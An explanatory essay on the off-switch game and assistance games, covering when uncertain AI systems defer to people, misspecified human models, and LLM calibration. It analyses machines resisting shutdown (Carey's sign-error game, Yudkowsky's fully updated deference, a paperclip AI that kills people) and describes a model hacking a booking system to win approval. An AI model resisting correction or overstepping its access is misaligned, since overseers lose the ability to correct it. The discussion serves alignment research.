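If being asked makes Alice worse off by 1 unit, asking is worth 17 to the unsure assistant, which still asks, and 39.5 to the confident one, which books without asking. In general, asking is better when the question makes Alice worse off by less than $\Delta$.

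The confident assistant is right to book without asking if its confidence is justified. But suppose the true range for bookings like this is −40 to 60, and the assistant is overconfident. It expects 40 from each booking but gets 10 on average, while asking would have brought 17. It also misses the answers that would have shown it how often it was wrong.

When the assistant asks also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deferring can help most before a system has committed itself, and may help less as side effects accumulate. For example, once the assistant has paid a non-refundable deposit, Alice can no longer get back to 0 by refusing.

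### When the person can be wrong

A machine also has less reason to ask if the person might give the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and a toddler could hardly judge whether it was driving badly.

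For adults, they use a simple model in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth $U$ is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If $\beta$ is 10, Alice turns down a hotel that would be worth 10 to her 27% of the time, and one worth 50 less than 1% of the time. Asking her is then worth about 16.5 to the unsure assistant, still well above the 10 it gets by booking. To the confident assistant, asking is worth about 39.5 and booking 40. It books without asking, even if the question costs nothing.

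When the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term with $\mu$ is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The term with $\sigma^2$ is what it gains because people are more likely to allow an action when it is better for them. This gain grows with the robot's doubt. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards 0 the gain disappears, and only the expected loss from a mistaken veto is left.

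Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell curve and the particular model of human error. They found that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting beats acting at once when the harm that the person would correctly stop is larger than the benefit that she would wrongly block:

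$$\Pr(\text{bad}) \times \text{average harm} \times \Pr(\text{she forbids it}) \;>\; \Pr(\text{good}) \times \text{average benefit} \times \Pr(\text{she forbids it}).$$

Her chance of forbidding the action is, one hopes, much higher on the left, where the action is bad.

To work out how reliable Alice has to be, suppose she gives the wrong answer equally often whether or not she wants the hotel.

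| Assistant's belief about the hotel's value to Alice | Book | Ask | Asking pays if it costs less than | Free asking pays if she errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
| exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | never | never |

The surer the assistant is that Alice wants the hotel, the less inconvenience or risk of a wrong answer it takes to stop it from asking. A system that is overconfident about what people want will therefore seldom defer to them, because asking nearly always causes some inconvenience and everyone makes mistakes.

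Designers should calibrate a machine's doubt to the evidence rather than make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that sees only a noisy sign of what its customer wants. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful to the customer when its doubt matched the evidence. Beyond that point, its usefulness fell, and it fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

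### Learning what a person prefers

In the original off-switch game, the robot's belief about $U$ is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. The person sends the robot a message containing choices she has made. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she likes each amount. The robot then has a new recipe that could replace her usual one. It can use the new recipe at once, defer to her or do nothing.

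Benavoli and colleagues assume *bounded rationality*, meaning that the person chooses sensibly but can't reliably tell apart two dishes she likes almost equally. Deferring to such a person is never the best move for a robot that is certain of her taste, but it can be for an uncertain one, depending on how unsure it is and how noisy her choices are. If sending messages carries a penalty, a certain robot never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They note that their results without this penalty hold even if the certain robot is wrong about her taste, so they cover a confident misreading.

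They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's taste never deferred. Three others that kept a range of possible tastes sometimes did, and they made similar decisions, although some used much cruder methods than others. The theorem already implied that the best-estimate robot would never defer, so the simulations don't add independent evidence against it. The useful finding is that even a rough measure of doubt preserved much of the deference.

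Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. This matters less than it seems, because with only two options any mistake means picking the worse one, so someone who occasionally minimises her utility behaves exactly like someone who occasionally errs. They also complain that the robot in the 2017 model never learns anything about the person's preferences, which is a real gap.

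A person can also look irrational when she isn't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who can't rank two options. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually require people to pick one. Someone who finds the two answers incomparable may pick differently on different days. A machine that assumes she can rank every pair will treat her as unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people decline to choose and having the machine represent some options as incomparable.

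Researchers have also begun to build assistants that play assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one that helps people build structures in the game Minecraft without knowing in advance what they want to build. People needed significantly fewer actions with its help than on their own. The paper contrasts this approach with the common method of training a model to produce single responses that people rate highly, which discourages the model from asking questions or hedging. In an assistance game, though, planning for many possible goals takes a lot of computation, and the assistant needs a good model of how people respond to its actions.

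Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation with a language model as an assistance game. On household tasks for users with hidden preferences, their method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were allowed to reason more. A language model simulated the users, and real people might answer less helpfully.

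### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a robot may then do best by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code is written for either an old or a new version of the operating system. The assistant can see which, but only the user knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

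| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying more, the user should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. This is because old code can do little damage, and always asking would stop it from running on the old system, where it works.

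This assistant hasn't misread anyone, so a failure to ask doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Its question doesn't tell the user which code it has. If it did, she would run the code only when it matched her system, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication doesn't guarantee this, and can even make the best strategy involve less deference.

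A machine might also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could then have reason to disable its off switch, gather the information and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the machine's calibration and where it gets its information.

### Neth's objections

Sven Neth raises two doubts about whether uncertainty would make a machine defer. One is that the machine might not value learning. The theorem about the off switch resembles an older one by the statistician I. J. Good on the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision turns out on average if one learns something before making it. Suppose an agent will learn one of several possible facts $E$ and then choose an action $f$. Good proved that

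$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

The left side is the value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that learns first can still do whatever it would have done anyway, so it can't expect to lose by learning.

The proof assumes that learning is free, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain to revise its probabilities correctly by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real machines may not fit these assumptions. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is limited. Both kinds of machine sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact revision by Bayes' rule also generally takes too much computation to be practical, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own reasoning.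 Neth shows that if there is any chance of such a fault, there is some situation where the machine should turn down free information.

This objection weakens the proof more than it weakens the practical case for uncertainty. If Alice's answer is always right and the assistant carries it out, asking never turns out worse than booking, whatever she wants. Even an assistant that cares only about the worst case loses nothing by asking her. Extra caution can therefore work against deference only if her answers may be wrong, which is the subject of Neth's other objection. If faulty reasoning sometimes makes the assistant do the opposite of what Alice said, the effect is the same as if she sometimes gave the wrong answer. The unsure assistant in the hotel example should still ask if it reverses her answer less than 31% of the time.

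Neth also objects that human signals can mislead. The assistant may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. The 1.2% limit in the table comes from his version of the hotel example, in which the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. He adds that at any rate of misleading answers above zero, an assistant could be confident enough not to ask.

He also distinguishes deferring from learning. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the confident assistant hears "no", it calculates that there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and that booking is worth about 2.8 on average. It would therefore book the hotel whatever she said, and would not agree to be bound by her answer. Good's theorem guarantees only that a machine will be willing to listen, since listening has no downside.

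Neth agrees that a machine with reasonable initial probabilities shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes, as the example of the toddler in the car shows. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right utility function, and he thinks the right initial probabilities are probably just as hard to write down. If those are badly wrong, the machine may ignore a justified "no".

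He is right that the theorem doesn't remove this dependence, though choosing initial probabilities and choosing a utility function may not be equally hard. A fixed utility function has to be right wherever the machine's actions matter, while a machine that can ask has to start with enough probability on harm. Alice's assistant, for example, would ask first with either range of values, −40 to 60 or −50 to 70. Benavoli and colleagues also show that, in one version of their game, a person never gains by lying to a machine that seeks only her benefit. That answers part of Neth's worry about deliberate deception, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes or several people with conflicting interests.

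Neth's most serious case is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, another of Russell's examples. A machine that is confident in the plan, and doubts that it will learn what people really want, might carry it out without asking. Whether it does so depends heavily on how much harm it thinks possible. Suppose it gives the plan a 99% chance of being worth 45 on average and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. It should ask if people answer wrongly less than about 18% of the time. It is surer of approval than the confident hotel assistant but can tolerate far more human error, because a veto could prevent far more harm. If it instead puts the chance of that harm at one in a million, it should ask only if people answer wrongly less than about once in 45,000 answers.

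Neth argues that even if machines defer in almost every case, a single failure could be irreversible, and people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. This is a strong argument against calling such machines provably safe, but a weaker one against building machines that are unsure of their goals, since a calibrated machine that estimated a 1% chance of disaster would ask first in most realistic conditions. The danger is greatest when a machine estimates almost no chance of disaster but the real chance is significant, or when its list of possible human preferences leaves out the true one.

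## What if the machine's model of people leaves out the truth?

A machine that is unsure what a person wants can still assume that the answer is among the possibilities it considers. If it isn't, the machine has a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses about people that does not contain the true one. More evidence can then make the machine more confident in a false hypothesis, which reduces its reason to ask the person what they want just as learning the truth would.

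### How evidence can make a machine sure of something false

Suppose the architect drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, so that half her drinks are tea. An assistant watches her choose 100 drinks, 50 of each. It ignores the time of day and considers only two hypotheses, that she picks tea 70% of the time or that she picks it 20% of the time. It starts by giving each hypothesis equal probability.

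A tea is 3.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.7 against 0.2), and a coffee is 0.375 times as likely (0.3 against 0.8). One of each therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 1.3125. The odds are about 4 to 1 after ten drinks and 230 to 1 after forty. After 100 drinks they are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{50} = 1.3125^{50} \approx 800{,}000$$

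to 1. Both hypotheses are false, and the assistant is all but certain of one of them.

Suppose bringing her the wrong drink does 1 unit of harm and asking her does 0.4. Before watching her, the assistant puts the chance that she wants tea at 45%, halfway between its two hypotheses. Its best guess is coffee, which it expects to be wrong 45% of the time, so it asks. After 100 drinks it puts the chance of tea at 70%, expects tea to be wrong 30% of the time, and stops asking. In fact tea is wrong half the time, so the assistant should have kept asking.

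*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, such a learner's probability ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate, even though all of them are wrong. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, for very large sets of hypotheses, the learner settles near those with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. For the architect's drinks, the divergence is 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 20% one. The difference of 0.136 per drink adds up to 13.6 over 100 drinks, which is a factor of $e^{13.6}$, or about 800,000, in favor of the 70% hypothesis. So the learner settles on the hypothesis that best predicts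 what the person does, but a machine acting on a different one might do her less harm.

Berk also showed that the learner may never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee by tossing a coin, and an assistant's only hypotheses are that she chooses tea 70% of the time or 30% of the time. These are equally far from the truth, so the odds depend only on how many more teas than coffees she has had. A surplus of ten teas favours the first hypothesis by about 4,800 to 1, and a surplus of ten coffees favours the second by as much. Surpluses of that size come and go by chance, so the assistant can be nearly certain of one hypothesis and later nearly certain of the other.

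A machine can recover if it gives the truth any probability at all. Suppose the architect's assistant had also allowed a one-in-a-million chance that half her drinks were tea. The 70% hypothesis would still be more probable after 100 drinks, but after 200 the correct one would be about 75 times as probable. It could never overtake the 70% hypothesis if its starting probability were zero. An assistant that had learned the 50% figure would still not distinguish mornings from afternoons, but it would ask her every time.

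The machine could also detect that its most probable hypothesis fits the data badly. If she really picked tea 70% of the time, she would pick it 50 or fewer times in only about 2 of every 100,000 sets of 100 drinks. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the bad fit because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. Designers can add a separate check of fit, but they must then decide what the machine should do when every hypothesis fails it.

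### From what people do to what they want

A machine that learns goals from behaviour also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's goals lead to her actions. Most methods assume that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They don't think any behavioural model will ever be free of errors.

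The usual assumption that people are roughly rational leaves out short-sightedness, for example. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who heads for a nearby reward because she looks only a few steps ahead and can't see a much larger one further off. A machine that assumes she is roughly rational concludes that the near reward is worth about as much to her as the far one. The paper tested several kinds of irrationality and found that they misled the machine far less when it knew which kind the person had. Sometimes the irrationality even helped the machine work out what the person wanted.

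A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper takes the only pack of peanuts she noticed, a machine that assumes she compared all the packs will infer that she likes this one best. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some such mistakes do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one for her true goal among the options the machine assumes she had, so the machine becomes confident that she wants the opposite.

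Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), whose results Skalse and Abate summarise, proved that a machine that tries to learn a person's goals and quirks together by watching her, and that prefers simple explanations, will always find some that fit the data but are useless. For example, "she wanted exactly what she did" explains any behaviour, but it implies that she wanted every mistake she made.

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described how such errors could enter the training of current models. She imagines a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name over somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The user would have objected if she had known about the hack, but training that takes her approval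 at face value rewards the hack as if it were what she wanted.

Dragan also worries about features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion may help a student learn, so people reward it, and the data include no cases of too much. She thinks it would help to keep a range of possible goals open instead of settling on one, because the data don't show whether a lot of persuasion is good. That approach wouldn't help in the restaurant example, where the feedback is wrong in the same direction every time.

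Around 2015, she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards without knowing that anyone valued it. She now expects a model like Google's Gemini to have learned that people value such things. But she worries that developers can't reliably turn what a model has learned about people into the goal it pursues, so the goal can still leave some of it out.

### How much does a small error in the model matter?

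Since no model of human behaviour is perfect, a lot depends on whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are pessimistic about the worst case but fairly optimistic about ordinary cases.

The worst case applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. However small the error allowed in the model, there is a possible person whom it fits that closely but whose real goal is still very far from the one the machine infers. But Hong and colleagues had to contrive this person, who behaves as the model predicts everywhere except in exactly the actions the machine recorded.

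For better-behaved people, they prove that

$$\text{average squared error in the goal} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the behavioural model},$$

where $c$ is larger when a person's behaviour depends more sharply on her goal. Under this bound, halving the error in the model halves the largest error that the goal can have on average. The proof requires, roughly, that making an option more valuable to someone never makes her less inclined to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. This sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

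The researchers tested the bound in simulations and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that modelled them as expert pilots could easily misjudge where the pad was. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the machine's model, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

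In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the goal. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure distance between goals. A goal that gives tea 0.01 and coffee 0 is numerically very close to one that gives tea 0 and coffee 0.01, but a machine that maximises the first will do the opposite of one that maximises the second. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that puts two goals at distance zero only if they rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. They also doubt the assumption that exactly one goal fits the data best, which rarely holds in practice.

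A small error can reverse a goal. If the architect picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, the usual model implies that she prefers tea, but at 49.9% it implies that she prefers coffee. Getting her preference backwards is harmless if she hardly cares which she gets, but harmful if she cares a lot and chooses almost at random because she is exhausted.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are reassuring only for fairly simple problems. In each of their tasks the machine had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the true value was among those it considered. Skalse and Abate's objection is stronger when a machine has to infer many things at once and then maximises what it has inferred.

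### When a robot should do as it is told

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a misspecified model affects whether a robot follows orders. In the paper's setup, a person orders the robot to take a particular action at each step, and the robot either obeys or chooses another action. An action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, which are usually good but sometimes mistaken.

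Milli and colleagues measure the robot's *obedience*, which is how often it follows orders, and its *autonomy advantage*, which is how much better the person does on average than if the robot had followed every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero by definition. They prove that a robot with a correct model never has a negative advantage, and that always obeying is its best policy only if the person never errs. In the long run, it gains most by overruling people who make many mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

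In the simulations, the robot had 10 possible actions at each step and 10 features, and the weights and features were drawn at random. The robot used the single set of weights that best explained the orders so far. At first it obeyed nearly every order. As it learned, it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

Benavoli and colleagues' robot with a single best estimate never deferred. But this one receives the order before it settles on an estimate and adjusts the estimate to fit, so it nearly always agrees with the first order it gets.

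Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model of the person. Getting the person's error rate wrong didn't matter, because this scaled all the estimated weights by the same factor and left their proportions unchanged. It can matter for a robot that averages over all the possible weights, which would otherwise be the best method. If the robot considered irrelevant features as well as the real ones, it obeyed more than it needed to, but in the long run it gained as much as a robot with the right list. If it was missing features, it obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed.

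A robot can misread a person's choice if its model leaves out a feature she cares about. Suppose it knows only the price and screen size of three laptops: a small cheap one, a large expensive one and one exactly in between. However it weighs price against size, one of the extremes scores at least as well as the middle one. The person orders the middle one because it has the keyboard she is used to. The robot's model doesn't include keyboards, so it can explain her order only as a mistake, and it buys her a different laptop. A longer list of features would have given it more ways to explain her order, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to give a robot too many features rather than too few.

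They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have agreed if it had received no others. A robot with enough features should nearly always be able to agree with a single order. If it often can't, it concludes that its model is probably wrong and obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

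### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the fault is in the machine's own code. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, one action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. The machine doesn't know which kind of person it serves, but it can learn this from her orders. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine calculates the action's value as 54 instead of −50.

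The faulty machine estimates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It may correctly learn which kind of person she is and still draw the wrong conclusion. The harm comes in the 5% of cases when the code is faulty and the action is worth −50. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$, so nobody should use this machine. Testing might not reveal the fault, because the faulty machine does exactly what a working one would with people for whom the action is worth 2.

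Carey then adds an off switch. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a *corrigible* system, one that lets people correct it, should shut down when told to. It should also have no incentive to press the switch itself or to stop people from pressing it, and it should build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands. Carey finds that the usual ways of adding a switch can violate each of these requirements.

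| How shutdown works | What happens in Carey's game | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey | The faulty machine ignores the command | Shut down when told to |
| The command overrides the machine, which can't avoid it | The person can average 0.9 | None in this game |
| The command overrides the machine, which can avoid reaching the switch | The faulty machine avoids it | Don't prevent shutdown; build only systems that obey |
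| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Even a working machine shuts down | Don't press your own switch |
| As above, with a reward equal to what it would have gained by carrying on | The faulty machine avoids the switch if this brings it even a small benefit | Don't prevent shutdown; build only systems that obey |

In the second row, the person orders the safe action and then tells the machine to shut down if it does something else. A working machine gives her a value of 1, and a faulty one shuts down before it can do damage, giving her 0. The expected value is therefore $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

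The result that uncertainty makes a machine defer doesn't cover this example, because it assumes the machine reasons correctly from a correct list of possibilities. Carey's faulty machine is uncertain about the person but gives no probability to an error in its own calculation. He argues that a machine relying on uncertainty alone for safety would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation.

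He also describes a machine that would pass the test for missing features. Suppose it can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It watches the person take the good action repeatedly and predicts her perfectly. After the trial period it takes the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the machine would never shut down.

Carey picked his numbers to make the game a losing one, so it isn't evidence of how common such faults are. But one counterexample is enough to show that a machine can be uncertain about what people want and still ignore them. He recommends a separate shutdown module that is small enough for people to check rigorously and works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The machine would also need a reason not to remove the module, and his last three designs show how hard it is to provide one.

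### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine that can foresee its own learning may resist correction while it is still uncertain about its goal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the argument with a machine that considers three possible goals equally likely. When it starts to pursue the first, it sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It infers that the first goal is wrong and gives the other two a 50% chance each.

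Suppose a compromise between these two goals would achieve 50 units of value, whichever goal is right. The machine could achieve 100 if it knew the right goal. People are less capable, but the machine believes that they know the right goal and would achieve 70 if it let them carry on alone. Shutting down therefore looks better than compromising, which is why we might expect an uncertain machine to let people switch it off.

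But the machine could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If the learning uses up 5 units, this option is worth 95, which is more than shutting down is worth. The machine has a reason to let people switch it off only as long as they know something that it can't find out for itself.

Designers might try to make the machine believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. But then it must also believe that what people do depends little on which goal is right, so it has no reason to think they would pursue the right one after switching it off. If nothing can resolve its doubt, it averages over the remaining goals and acts as though the average were its one fixed goal.

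A machine's fully updated goal is whatever it would want after learning everything it can. If this is close to what people want, there is no problem. If it isn't, and the machine can predict what it will end up wanting, it has the same reasons to resist shutdown as a machine that had the wrong goal from the beginning. It also has a reason to stop people from changing how it learns. Yudkowsky suggests looking for a machine that could believe its reasoning about its goal will go wrong however much evidence it gathers, and that shutting down is therefore best. Nobody had worked out how to build one when he wrote the entry.

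Scott Alexander turned the argument into a short dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and guesses blue. People try to switch it off. They point out that if it lets them, they will probably fill the universe with something in the right colour, and that it cares more about the colour than about paperclips. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, so it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour, but it had never considered that people might not want paperclips.

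Defenders of goal uncertainty can reply that if the true goal is on the machine's list and the machine learns correctly, it is right that people would get 95 if it stayed on and only 70 if it shut down, so its refusal to shut down would be good for them. If the true goal isn't on the list, they can blame the list. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* grants that uncertainty about a goal matters only while there is more to learn about it, but still doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling.

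This reply is correct about where the fault lies, but it gives up the hope many people had that a machine unsure of its goal would let people fix it even if its designers had made a mistake about human values. If the machine defers only until it has finished learning, its designers still need a list of possible goals and a learning method that lead it to the right answer. Goal uncertainty could still be useful for a long time before then, because a machine with a great deal left to learn would keep deferring, and its designers could use that time to improve its list.

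Alexander also published an exchange between Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky about the argument. Russell said that the paperclip machine could arise only if someone gave zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of three colours. He argued that a machine should begin with a very broad range of goals and narrow it gradually. He added that waiting and watching are actions too, so a machine whose presence might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, should propose to stay and let people refuse. He also said that if the machine's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without it.

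Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning before it is certain, once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering. He thinks any learning method anyone now knows how to write down would by then have left the machine with a goal so far from human values that pursuing that goal would destroy everything people care about. He agreed with Russell that finding a method for learning human values is much easier than writing the values down, and that this is progress towards a machine nobody would need to switch off. But he doesn't think it helps people switch off a machine whose learning method is wrong.

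According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Russell thinks this can be prevented by having the machine start with a broad enough range of possible goals, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to specify such a range. Carey's example of a sign error gives Yudkowsky some support, because a broad range of goals doesn't help if the machine miscalculates what each goal implies.

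Russell's figure of 99.9% is based on the assumption that a small error in the goal leads to a small loss, and whether it does depends on the error. People lose very little if the machine slightly misjudges how much they like tea. But if it leaves out something they can't do without, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result implies that they could lose nearly everything, even if the goal is right in every other respect. The machine would expect to achieve 95 in either case, and would resist being switched off just as firmly.

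## Do today's language models know when an instruction is unclear to them?

The machines in the off-switch game and its variants keep a list of what a person might want, with a probability for each possibility. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has no such list that anyone can read. Researchers instead have to judge its confidence from the probability it gives to its answer, how it words the answer, or whether it asks a question before acting.

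### How researchers measure calibration

The usual method needs questions with known answers. Researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Here are made-up results for 400 answers in four groups of 100:

| Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
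| 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 85% | 14 points |

This model is overconfident in every group. When it is 99% sure it should be wrong once in a hundred answers, but it is wrong 15 times. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap. With $B$ groups of equal size,

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b| = \frac{5+10+15+14}{4} = 11 \text{ points}.$$

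A badly calibrated model can still give useful warnings. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that is 90% sure whenever it is right and 80% sure whenever it is wrong. Its percentages are off, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake. AUROC, the standard measure of this ability, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The model in the table scores about 67%.

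Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using about 600,000 prompts. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and calibration error, the gap between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, had no significant correlation with accuracy. But confidence was a better guide to which answers were right in the more accurate models. AUROC, which measures this, rose from 52% for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, to 86% for the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

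The overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which they call pre-training, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Plaut and colleagues point out that this finding doesn't hold for models tuned for chat. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues also report severe overconfidence in models after the later training, while the pre-trained versions of the same models often remain well calibrated.

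*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation, which predicts that a pre-trained model will be calibrated about the meaning of its answer when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. The paper's experiments found this calibration across question-answering tasks. The models lost it after they were trained to follow instructions, and also when they reasoned step by step, presumably because a model can't predict which answer its reasoning will lead to. The architect's assistant would be trained to follow instructions and would probably reason before acting, so the architect could not count on it to be as well calibrated as the pre-trained model it was built from.

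The probabilities that models assign to their answers can still help identify which answers to withhold. Plaut and colleagues withheld any answer whose probability fell below a threshold, which they set using only 20 questions with known answers. Right answers scored 1 point, withheld answers 0 and wrong answers −2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, which is less impressive because a model can score 0 by never answering.

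### Why a model might guess anyway

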